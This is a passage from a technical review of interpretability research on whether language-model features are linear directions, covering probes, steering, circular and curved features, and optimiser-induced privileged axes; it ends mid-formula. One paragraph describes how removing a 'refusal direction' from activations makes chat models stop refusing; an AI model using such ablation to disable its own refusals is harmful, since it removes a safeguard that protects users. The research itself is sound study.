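Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that these are different hypotheses and that evidence for one need not support another. Part of their argument is that an offset and a probe respond differently to a change of units. Suppose a layer with two units stores a feature along (1, 1), and a probe with the weights (1, 1) reads it:

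1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2

If we double the first unit's output and halve every weight that reads from it, the network computes exactly what it did before. But the feature now lies along (2, 1), and the probe needs the weights (½, 1) to give the same reading of 2. The feature and probe vectors used to be identical, and now their cosine similarity is 0.8. Scaling by ten instead of two would reduce it to about 0.2.

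Researchers often compare probes in this way with steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A high similarity does not by itself confirm that both methods found the same feature, because it depends partly on the units. The problem is worst inside attention heads, where a model compares vectors called queries and keys. We can apply any invertible linear map to the queries and a compensating one to the keys without changing what a standard head computes, so we cannot infer anything certain about the computation from the angle between two keys.

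Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it. A successful probe shows that a property is linearly readable at some point in the model, but showing that later layers use it requires an intervention.

In 2024 Kiho Park and others tried to unify several versions of the idea that features are directions. They chose a way of measuring angles that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary separately. Their theory applies only to a model's last layer, while most experiments find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and nobody has explained this mismatch. Other researchers pointed out that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so perpendicular concepts are weaker evidence than they seem.

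### Reasons to expect linearity

Elhage and colleagues gave three arguments for linearity in 2022. The first is that simple computations produce linear representations. A neuron that compares its input with a template fires more strongly when the match is closer, so its output represents a feature's strength along one direction.

The second argument is that the next layer can read a linearly stored feature directly, whereas the network would need at least one layer to decode a feature stored nonlinearly. Finally, separate directions should help a network generalise, because whatever it learns to do with one feature carries over to inputs that combine it with unfamiliar features.

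They also worked out what an alternative might look like. Two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 can share a single number t if the network rounds x down to one of Z levels and uses the gaps between levels for y:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62, this gives t = (3 + 0.62)/10 = 0.362. The first decimal place gives x roughly, as 0.3, and the remaining digits give y exactly. No linear method can pack two independent numbers into one so accurately.

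A network cannot round exactly, but it can approximate the jumps with steep slopes. Even then, with only three levels, this code had a smaller error than linear compression. But it needs about 36 neurons to pack and unpack the numbers, and the network has to unpack them before doing much else with them. Elhage and colleagues also thought that such a code would be hard to learn through training. Their arguments make it plausible that networks mostly use linear codes, but a network could still use a nonlinear one wherever the benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

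### The Othello board

The best-known test of the hypothesis first produced evidence against it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The training data listed moves but did not show the board. A nonlinear probe could still recover from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Changing the activations to match a different board changed the moves the model predicted.

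Linear probes did poorly, so the model seemed to compute and use the state of the board without storing it along directions. Olah suggested that the model might still be using a linear code for a different set of features, but the evidence published by then went against this.

Neel Nanda and others confirmed the suggestion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Linear probes for black and white discs reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same pattern layer by layer, with accuracy for "mine" and "yours" rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three.

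The difference arises because the model predicts the moves of both players. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and t can reproduce this product. The direction that means "black" on black's turn means "white" on white's turn, so a linear probe has no single direction to use for black, but a nonlinear probe can learn the product.

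Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's internal representation of the board by adding and subtracting these directions. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it was using the directions to predict moves.

This result supported the linear hypothesis, but it also shows how hard the hypothesis can be to refute. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. If researchers choose the feature after seeing the activations, they can always find a linear one by picking a direction and naming whatever it tracks.

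The weak form of the hypothesis covers only some features, so its defenders can also dismiss any counterexample as a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore consider the weak form harder to test than the strong one. They propose that every claim of linearity specify the model, the place in the model, the feature, the set of inputs and the allowed error. The claim should also state whether it is about reading the feature from the model or about how the model uses it.

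By that standard, the original claim that this model stores black and white discs linearly is still false, although the separate claim about "mine" and "yours" is true. The change of feature was not arbitrary, because Olah proposed it before the test, it suits a game whose rules are the same for both players, and the interventions independently supported it. A feature found by trying hundreds of descriptions until one fitted would deserve less confidence. In the discussion under *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith agreed that it is hard to design experiments that test the linear hypothesis in isolation, and suggested making this a research priority.

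### Weekdays on a circle

Days of the week are a natural candidate for a feature that is not a single direction, because after Sunday they start again. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and put day k on a circle at the angle 2πk/7, or about 51 degrees per day. Each day then has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle:

| Day | k | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
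| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Adding days is a rotation around the circle. With Monday as day 0, three days after Saturday is day 5 + 3 = 8. Its angle is one full turn plus about 51 degrees, which is the angle for Tuesday, so wrapping around the week needs no extra rule.

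One axis is not enough. The cosine is the same for day k and day 7 − k, so it cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. A slightly tilted axis would give all seven days different values, but it still would not work for this kind of arithmetic. Moving on by one day would have to multiply the value by one constant and add another, and no such rule returns to its starting point after exactly seven steps.

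Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features like this in language models. They defined a feature with several dimensions as reducible to simpler ones if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place might be independent parts, and breeds of dog might be parts that are never active together, but a circle does not split in either way.

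They used sparse autoencoders to search for such features, grouping similar decoder directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time and measuring how irreducible the resulting shape was. In GPT-2 they found circles for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century, all three among the top 28 of 1,000 groups. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months.

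To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday. The number of correct answers varied a great deal:

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2's activations contain the circles, but its answers are about as accurate as guessing, so the presence of a circle doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

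For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a probe that maps the activations at the word "Monday" to the right point on the circle. They then moved that point to another day and replaced the rest of the activations with their average over all the prompts, which removed any other clue to the original day. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing all of the layer's activations with those from a prompt about the new day, so the circle's two coordinates carried nearly all the relevant information.

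They also repeated the experiment with the plane that the autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so negative numbers mean success. In layer 8 the ordinary probe did slightly better, with −2.58 against −2.01. But when they used the same two planes in layer 6, the probe's plane scored about 0.03 and the autoencoder's −2.32. The autoencoder had apparently found a more stable plane than the probe had, even though none of its individual directions was the feature.

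Two further results count against treating the seven points around the circle as seven separate features that share a plane, like the five features in the pentagon of the 2022 toy model. When Engels and colleagues put the activations at many other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. And "very late on Monday" landed closer to Tuesday than plain "Monday" did, while "very early on Monday" landed closer to Sunday. The points between the days therefore have a meaning, which they would not have if the days were seven unrelated features.

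It is much less clear how common such features are. The researchers found few others they could interpret. They could not tell whether few exist, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the method misses them.

### Counting characters on a curve

In October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues described a curved representation in much more detail in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives text as numbered tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains. To break lines correctly, it has to count the characters in the line so far, work out the line width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit.

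A linear probe can read a quantity from a model's activations even when the model does not store that quantity along a line. A probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the 150 points formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. The probe succeeded because the curve rises fairly steadily along one direction.

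Two interventions supported the claim that the model uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

One of the two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for the extra dimensions is resolution. A model that placed 150 counts along a straight line would need either very large activations for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep the counts well apart without very large activations.

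The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the width of the line, and an attention head makes comparisons by taking dot products. If the count and the width were each one number, the dot product would just multiply them. A line with 45 of 50 characters used is about to end, and a line with 30 of 75 used has plenty of room, but the head could not distinguish them because 45 × 50 and 30 × 75 both equal 2,250.

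With curves, the head can do better by twisting the character-count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A count of 45 might line up with a width of 50, for example. The dot product is then largest when only a few characters remain, whatever the line width. One such head is not precise enough, since the clearest example gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish these cases.

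To decide whether the next word fits, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the word in nearly perpendicular parts of the space. A flat boundary then separates the words that fit from those that don't. In this computation, the model manipulates curved features with linear operations, and the last step is also close to linear.

The researchers found the curve with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that had ten million latents. Ten of these latents cover the character count, each active over a limited range. One might be active from 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and combining them reconstructs the curve quite closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

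A dictionary of directions can describe a curve, but only in pieces. Gurnee and colleagues call the result a "complexity tax". Someone who saw only the latents would have to trace many connections between overlapping ranges, when a simpler description is that one curve rotates to match another. But the team had made little progress when they first tried to find the count with one-dimensional probes, and they learned what to look for from the latents.

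In this case, larger dictionaries mostly did not cut the curve into ever smaller pieces. Dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with similar ranges, although some latents split according to the width of the line.

### Features with several dimensions

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three open models, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, store the numbers in addition problems on a spiral, another example of a curved representation. Part of the representation grows steadily with the number, and part moves around circles, so that, for example, numbers with the same last digit share a position on one of them. The models appear to add by combining rotations, much as in the weekday example, and intervening on the spiral changed their answers.

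Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) to the early results on circles. Olah thought the 2022 definition had confused the claim that each feature has one dimension with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* had referred readers to an appendix on features with several dimensions, but Olah admitted that the team never published it.

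The revised definition drops the first claim and keeps the second. Features must still combine by addition, and making a feature stronger must only lengthen its vector, without changing what the feature means. Olah considers the second claim the one worth defending, because most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, whereas a failure of mathematical linearity would mean going "back to the drawing board".

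The weekday circle fits the revised definition well. Engels and colleagues found a third dimension that tracks intensity and makes the circle larger or smaller. The shape is therefore closer to a cone, on which each day is a straight ray from the tip. Moving along a ray changes the intensity, and moving around the cone changes the day. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in this sense.

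The definition also explains why linear probes work on such features. A single direction is still enough to identify Monday. In the table above, the cosine is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for every other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. Any number of linear probes can therefore succeed on a circular feature, and their success is not evidence that the feature is one-dimensional.

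The character count fits too, since Gurnee and colleagues treat every point on their curve as a ray whose strength can vary. The number spiral is harder to fit because its straight part grows with the number. A larger number therefore generally has a longer vector, so length no longer represents only strength. Shifting the whole spiral by a constant might reduce the problem, but nobody has shown that it does.

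Allowing features to have several dimensions makes the hypothesis more accurate but makes them harder to list. The weekdays could be listed as one circle, two axes or seven directions. Olah suggests using continuity to decide. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, one continuous feature is the more natural description. The test with "very early" and "very late" found roughly this kind of placement.

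### Layered codes in recurrent networks

One counterexample falls outside even the revised definition. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep all their memory in a single vector. The smallest networks distinguished positions in the sequence by storing the item at each position at a different scale. Lee and colleagues compare the result to the layers of an onion.

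A simplified version has two letters and two positions. Store the letter a along (1, 0) and the letter b along (0, 1), with the first letter at full size and the second at a tenth of it:

| Sequence | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) |

The vectors are all different, so no information is lost. A network can recover the second letter by identifying the first, subtracting its contribution and decoding what remains. But no linear probe can detect "the second letter is a", because it would have to score both (a, a) and (b, a) higher than (a, b). If the probe has weights p and q, the first condition requires p to be greater than q, and the second requires q to be greater than p.

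This code breaks the rule that scaling changes only the strength of a feature. Shrinking the vector for "a in first position" to a tenth of its length turns it into the vector for "a in second position". Csordás and colleagues confirmed the code by learning the scale for each position and using those scales to swap items in the stored sequence.

The study refutes the claim that all neural networks store all their features linearly. It is less certain how far the result applies to modern language models, because the networks were small, the task was artificial, and the larger networks in the same study had linear codes. A transformer can also attend to earlier tokens, so it has less need to compress a whole sequence into one vector.

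Even if some codes are nonlinear, letting researchers search for features with any function they like is too permissive. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm and pass the usual intervention tests. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match with randomly initialised language models that could not do the task at all.

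A claim about features therefore means something only if the code is restricted in some way. Linearity is one restriction, and a circle in a plane is another that is nearly as strict, because it has few adjustable parameters. The result is a reason to specify a simple shape in advance, though it is not evidence that the networks use linear codes.

### Common facts and rare ones

Most of these studies ask whether a particular feature is linear. Jack Merullo and colleagues asked in 2025 what makes some linear and others not. They looked at facts that link a subject to an object, such as a country and its capital. For each relation, they tried to predict the model's final vector for the object from its earlier vector for the subject h, using a single formula

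Wh + b

with the same matrix W and the same constants b for every pair.

The formula worked for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work by Evan Hernandez and others had found the same contrast between these two relations, although the models had learned both well. A model can evidently learn a fact without storing the relation in this linear form.

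Merullo and colleagues found a correlation between frequency and linearity, but Lee and colleagues note that nobody knows whether frequency causes linearity. If the pattern is general, linear methods will look most successful on common, well-studied concepts and be least reliable for rare ones. The many published examples of linear features would then give too favourable a picture, because researchers tend to start with familiar concepts.

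### What steering shows

Steering is often the strongest evidence that a direction matters, because it changes what the model does. But it supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. The weekday circle provides an example. Subtracting Monday's coordinates from Tuesday's gives a steering vector of about (−0.38, 0.78). Added to Monday, it produces exactly Tuesday, so it looks like a direction for "one day later". Added to Friday, it gives

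(−0.90, −0.43) + (−0.38, 0.78) = (−1.28, 0.35),

which is at an angle of about 165 degrees. The nearest day is Thursday, at 154 degrees. If the model reads the day from the angle, the same vector moves Monday forward by a day and Friday back by one. A researcher who had tested it only on Monday would have reported a success.

The circular representation of the days of the week fits some versions of the linear representation hypothesis but not others. A linear probe can identify each day, and the circle as a whole can add to other features, but the offset from one day to the next is not constant.

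Yao and colleagues raise a related problem with a well-known result on refusal. In 2024 Andy Arditi and others found a vector in chat models by subtracting one average of activations from another. Adding the vector made the models refuse requests, and removing the component along it made them stop refusing. The effect of adding the vector depends on its length as well as its direction, while the effect of removing the component depends only on the direction. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions work, but argue that the conclusion drawn from them together, that there is a single refusal direction, is stronger than either test establishes.

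Steering strength can be hard to compare across studies. Some methods scale steering vectors to a common length, while others keep their original length, so multiplying a vector by 5 can produce changes of different sizes in different papers. The same change can also be large relative to the activations in one layer and small in a later one, because activations tend to grow through a model.

A direction may change meaning within a single conversation. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2026 that statements on the "factual" side of a direction at the start of a conversation could be on the "non-factual" side by the end. Steering along the same direction also had different effects at different points in the conversation. In the terms Lee and colleagues propose, a probe tested on short prompts supports a claim only about short prompts, and researchers have to test the claim again for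 long conversations.

### Knowledge without a stored feature

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* asks both how a model stores its features and whether everything the model can do depends on stored features. What Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis assumes that all features are directions and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. Together, these assumptions imply that a long enough list of directions would fully describe a model.

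Smith gives separate reasons to doubt each part. A direction might hold something like the counter that a program uses to repeat a step ten times. Such a counter would be perfectly linear and have a clear role in the computation but match nothing in the input or output, so someone who tried to label it from the texts that activate it would probably fail.

The other doubt applies whatever shape features have. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith distinguishes explicit representations from tacit ones, in which a system behaves as if it followed a rule that it stores nowhere. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may prefer one move to another because a search through many later positions favours it. The program stores the resulting preference but may not store the reasons in any single place. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search inside a language model and uses chess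 only because the example is clear. Many animals behave in ways that help them reproduce, but they do not represent reproduction as a goal. If a model pursued a goal in this way, a complete and correctly labelled list of its directions might contain no entry for the goal.

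## Whether the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary

A feature that is a direction can point anywhere in the residual stream, so there is no obvious reason for it to lie along a single coordinate. A few lines of algebra show why the rotation argument in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al.) works.

Let R be a rotation and Rᵀ the rotation that undoes it, and replace every vector h in the stream with Rh. A block that used to read the stream through a matrix W<sub>in</sub> can read it through W<sub>in</sub>Rᵀ instead. It then receives

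W<sub>in</sub>RᵀRh = W<sub>in</sub>h,

which is what it received before. A block that used to write through W<sub>out</sub> can write through RW<sub>out</sub>, so that its output arrives already rotated. If we also adjust the model's first and last matrices in this way, the model gives the same output for every input.

For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates and holds (2, 1). A neuron with input weights (1, 3) computes 2 + 3 = 5. The same rotation turns the stream vector into (0.4, 2.2) and the weights into (−1.8, 2.6). The neuron still computes −0.72 + 5.72 = 5, although both coordinates of the stream have changed.

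All rotated versions of a model make the same predictions, so they have the same training loss. If training ended at one of them at random, each feature would spread over many coordinates, typically contributing about 1/√d of its size to each of the stream's d coordinates.

### Coordinates twenty times larger than the rest

Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported in 2022 that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers had values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. This pattern would be unlikely if the axes were arbitrary.

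Dettmers was trying to run large models with numbers rounded to 8 bits, which makes such outliers a practical problem. An 8-bit number has about 255 usable levels. If one value in a vector is 60 and the others lie between −3 and 3, levels spaced evenly from −60 to 60 are about 0.47 apart, so only 13 of them cover the range that contains all the other values.

These large values puzzled interpretability researchers because they lay along single coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in about 131,000 tokens of test text.

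The cut-off of 6 was arbitrary, so they also used a measure that does not need one. Kurtosis describes how much of a set of numbers' variation comes from extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / [average of (x − μ)²]²,

where μ is the mean. Numbers from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, have a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a random direction in a space with many dimensions look like Gaussian numbers, and so does a sum of many such directions. If features ignore the axes, the 1,280 numbers in one stream vector should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3.

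Suppose 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1 and the last is 20. The average square is (1,279 + 400)/1,280 ≈ 1.31 and the average fourth power is (1,279 × 3 + 160,000)/1,280 ≈ 128, so the kurtosis is 128/1.31², or about 74. If the same vector of length 20 were spread evenly over all the axes, it would add only 20/√1,280 ≈ 0.56 to each coordinate and leave the kurtosis close to 3.

The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution. After a random rotation, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the model's own axes. A kurtosis of 3 in the original activations would not have shown that the axes were arbitrary, because features that lie along the axes could also have a kurtosis of 3 if their values were Gaussian.

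### Looking for the cause

The 2021 argument had set aside the normalisation step, which rescales the stream before each block reads it. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, and both operations depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that divides the whole vector by its typical coordinate size and applies a single learned scale, which works the same way however the axes are rotated. The model with this version performed as well as the old one, but its activations were, if anything, more extreme.

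Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that the cause might be rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small one's digits. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The new normalisation let the researchers test this by rotating the whole trained model, as in the derivation above. The loss rose slightly, by much less than it varies between training runs with different random starting weights, so the finished model gained almost nothing from its particular axes.

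Rounding could still matter during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

- In the **shared** version, every block used the same rotation to read the stream and its inverse to write to it. All blocks computed in one common set of axes, but the stream used another.
- In the **independent** version, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two blocks had a set of axes in common.

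Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to learn well. In both, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. But the extreme values reappeared in the shared model's activations after the rotation into the blocks' axes, at about the same level as in the ordinary model. The independent model showed only a slight effect, mostly in its early layers.

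The stream had no outliers, even though the model adds large and small contributions together there, which is strong evidence against the rounding explanation. The outliers appeared in the axes in which the model stores its weights, and were strong only when all the blocks shared those axes. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, was the cause, but said they could not show this conclusively.

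### What Adam does to a rotated model

The model's optimiser was Adam, which, with its variants, trains most transformers. The simplest alternative, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the weight affects the loss. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the gradient's square. It then moves the weight by an amount proportional to

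m / √v.

This gives each weight its own step size, so the result depends on the axes. Suppose two weights have the gradients (24, 7). On the first step, m is each weight's gradient and √v is its absolute value, so Adam moves both weights by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). Now rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient. The gradient becomes (25, 0), and Adam moves only along that axis, which is the direction (0.96, 0.28) in the original coordinates. The two steps differ in direction by about 29 degrees, although the model and gradient are the same. Gradient descent would move along the gradient in both cases.

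Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, using several optimisers. They also designed a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients into random axes, calculates m and v there and rotates the resulting step back. Each group of weights gets its own fixed rotation, so Adam's step sizes no longer depend on the stream's axes.

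Most of these models also used a normalisation with a single scale, like the one in the 2023 experiments, and a modified softmax in attention. The standard softmax makes the weights an attention head gives to different tokens sum to 1. Even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, and it usually goes to the first token. The modified softmax lets the weights sum to less than 1.

The table gives the kurtosis of the stream and the perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

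| Optimiser | Normalisation scale | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | single | modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | single | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent | single | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| Rotated Adam | single | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| Rotated Adam | one per coordinate | modified | 381 | 26.7 |
| Rotated Adam | single | standard | 323 | 27.3 |

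The first four rows support the Adam explanation. Training with gradient descent nearly eliminates the outliers, but those models trained for eight times as long, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Rotated Adam is a better test because its models trained for the same time as those using ordinary Adam and reached almost the same perplexity.

The last two rows show that outliers can have causes other than the axes Adam uses. Outliers returned when each coordinate had its own normalisation scale, even with rotated Adam. Elhage and colleagues had ruled out normalisation because the outliers remained after they changed it. But their model still used Adam, so the experiment showed only that normalisation was not necessary for outliers. The effect of the standard softmax is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention scores and treats all the stream's axes alike.

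Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that the outliers and the attention to the first token are connected in some models, although they describe them as separate problems. They also trained larger sets of models for longer and measured the tokens after the first separately. In a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters, rotated Adam alone reduced the kurtosis on those tokens from 142 to 20. In a Llama-style model of the same size, the kurtosis stayed at about 170. Adding the modified softmax reduced it to about 7 in both models.

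Kaul and colleagues propose that Adam produces outliers because some coordinates happen to have unusually small squared gradients early in training. Adam divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients, so the weights that write to those coordinates take large steps and grow large, and then the activations do too. In the researchers' ordinary model, the coordinates with the largest output weights did have unusually small values of v. This fits the proposal but does not show which came first, because weights that are already large could also end up with smaller gradients.

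Larger models have these outliers too. Llama 3.1 8B has an average kurtosis of 55, and 1,227 on the first token. Removing the outliers also reduces the damage from storing weights at lower precision. When Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights of an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters to 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 13.4 to about 3,578. With both of their changes, it rose only from 13.3 to 13.6.

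Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, isolated the effect of Adam's separate step sizes in attention heads rather than the residual stream. Rotating an attention head's query and key matrices together leaves their product, and so the head's output, unchanged. Singh trained pairs of models that differed only by such a rotation. Gradient descent kept each pair equivalent, and so did a version of Adam with a single step size for all coordinates. Ordinary Adam made the models in each pair diverge on the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56% of their size.

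Singh also varied how much Adam's step sizes were shared on a simpler task, reconstructing a 40-by-40 table with a simple underlying structure from a limited number of measurements. As the step sizes became more alike, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.20. These experiments show that separate step sizes are enough to make Adam treat equivalent models differently, though they don't measure the residual stream.

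The rotation argument is therefore correct about what a transformer can compute but wrong as a prediction about trained models. It shows that many sets of weights are equally good, and people inferred that training would pick one without regard to the axes, but they overlooked the optimiser. Similarly, the separate normalisation scales don't restrict what the model can compute, since one can multiply them into the next matrix, but they can affect what it learns.

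### Whether the axes carry meaning

Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates have extreme values whatever the input, so an extreme value need not carry information about the text. They suspect that these outliers are side effects of the optimiser and represent nothing. The more interesting question for interpretability is whether ordinary coordinates carry more information than random directions.

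In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues tested whether the axes are arbitrary by comparing how 12 language models from six families responded to the same 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model, they found the single coordinate of another whose values followed it most closely. They chose these matches using some of the sentences and measured the correlation on others. Then they randomly rotated one model's activations and repeated the test.

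If two models each have a coordinate that tracks plural nouns perfectly, the correlation between those coordinates is 1. Rotating one model's activations by 45 degrees, so that this coordinate mixes equally with an unrelated one, reduces the correlation to about 0.71. The rotation preserves all distances between the sentences' activations, so the drop comes only from the choice of axes.

The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Even a correlation of 0.27 means that a coordinate explains only about 7% of the variation in its partner. The researchers also searched for the best-matching rotation, which did much better than the models' own axes, so they call the axes "partially canonical".

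They found the same order in two other comparisons:

- **Brain activity.** They matched the models' coordinates to small regions of the human language network, which brain scans had recorded while people read the sentences. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.
- **Properties of language.** These included whether a sentence is grammatical and how people rate a word's emotional tone. Depending on the property, the original axes did better than rotated ones in 9 to 12 of the 12 models.

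A linear readout of these properties also relied on fewer coordinates in the original axes than in rotated ones. However, part of this gap could arise simply because some coordinates vary unusually strongly, and a random rotation mixes them into every axis. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of each sentence and some last tokens because their extreme activations had inflated the results, but some coordinates could still vary this way on the remaining tokens.

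The effect mostly develops during training. In Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, the average gap between original and rotated axes was about 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero. It reached 0.014 by the end of training, and the largest increase came after about 60 billion tokens. Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, showed much the same pattern, so the effect does not require attention.

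One possible explanation is again the Adam optimiser, which may make a few MLP neurons contribute most of what reaches a stream coordinate. The coordinate would then respond to roughly the same things as those neurons. Similar neurons can develop in different models, so similar stream coordinates could too. De Varda and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not tested it. Such a coordinate could still be polysemantic, because the test measures only whether it carries more information than a random direction.

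The matching method comes from *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). In work that appeared in full in 2026, they found that networks for vision and hearing, and the sensory areas of the brain, also match each other better in their own axes than in rotated ones. The original axes come much closer to the best possible match in those systems than in language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require the same units to serve more purposes. The architecture may also matter, since common image networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit, including those in the residual stream, while language models do not apply one to the stream.

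### Special axes that differ between runs

Even if a network depends on its axes, another training run may not produce the same ones. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) examines these two issues separately in image classifiers.

One experiment tested whether the axes matter by rotating the inputs to one layer's nonlinear function, freezing that layer and retraining the layers after it. It then repeated this layer by layer. If the axes were arbitrary, the later layers could have learned to undo each rotation. They could not, and the network ended up about as inaccurate as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

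To test whether separate training runs produce similar neurons, researchers paired up the neurons of two networks as well as possible and measured how closely the paired neurons' activations matched. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less closely than two untrained networks with random weights.

Brown and colleagues made the runs agree better by copying the first few blocks from one network into another and training only the rest. In two architectures with residual connections, copying and freezing just two blocks clearly improved agreement. They suggest that a residual stream may carry the axes of the early blocks through to later ones.

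These results and those of Khosla and colleagues can both be true, because the two groups made different comparisons. Brown and colleagues asked whether neurons match closely from one run to another, while Khosla and colleagues asked whether they match better than rotated axes do. Neurons can match poorly across runs and still match better than rotated axes. This also happens in language models, where two copies of Pythia 160M trained from different random starts had an average correlation of only 0.30. A researcher who understands one coordinate of a model therefore can't assume that a retrained copy will have a close counterpart.

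### Special directions that are not axes

The rotation argument concerns only the coordinates, so some directions in the stream may still be more important than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, reports a set of directions that seem to have an unusual role. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds one direction in each layer for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later.

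To find the directions, the researchers measured how a small change to the stream in layer ℓ affects the final layer, and averaged this effect over positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix J<sub>ℓ</sub>. Multiplying it by the output matrix W<sub>U</sub>, which scores every token, gives

W<sub>U</sub>J<sub>ℓ</sub>,

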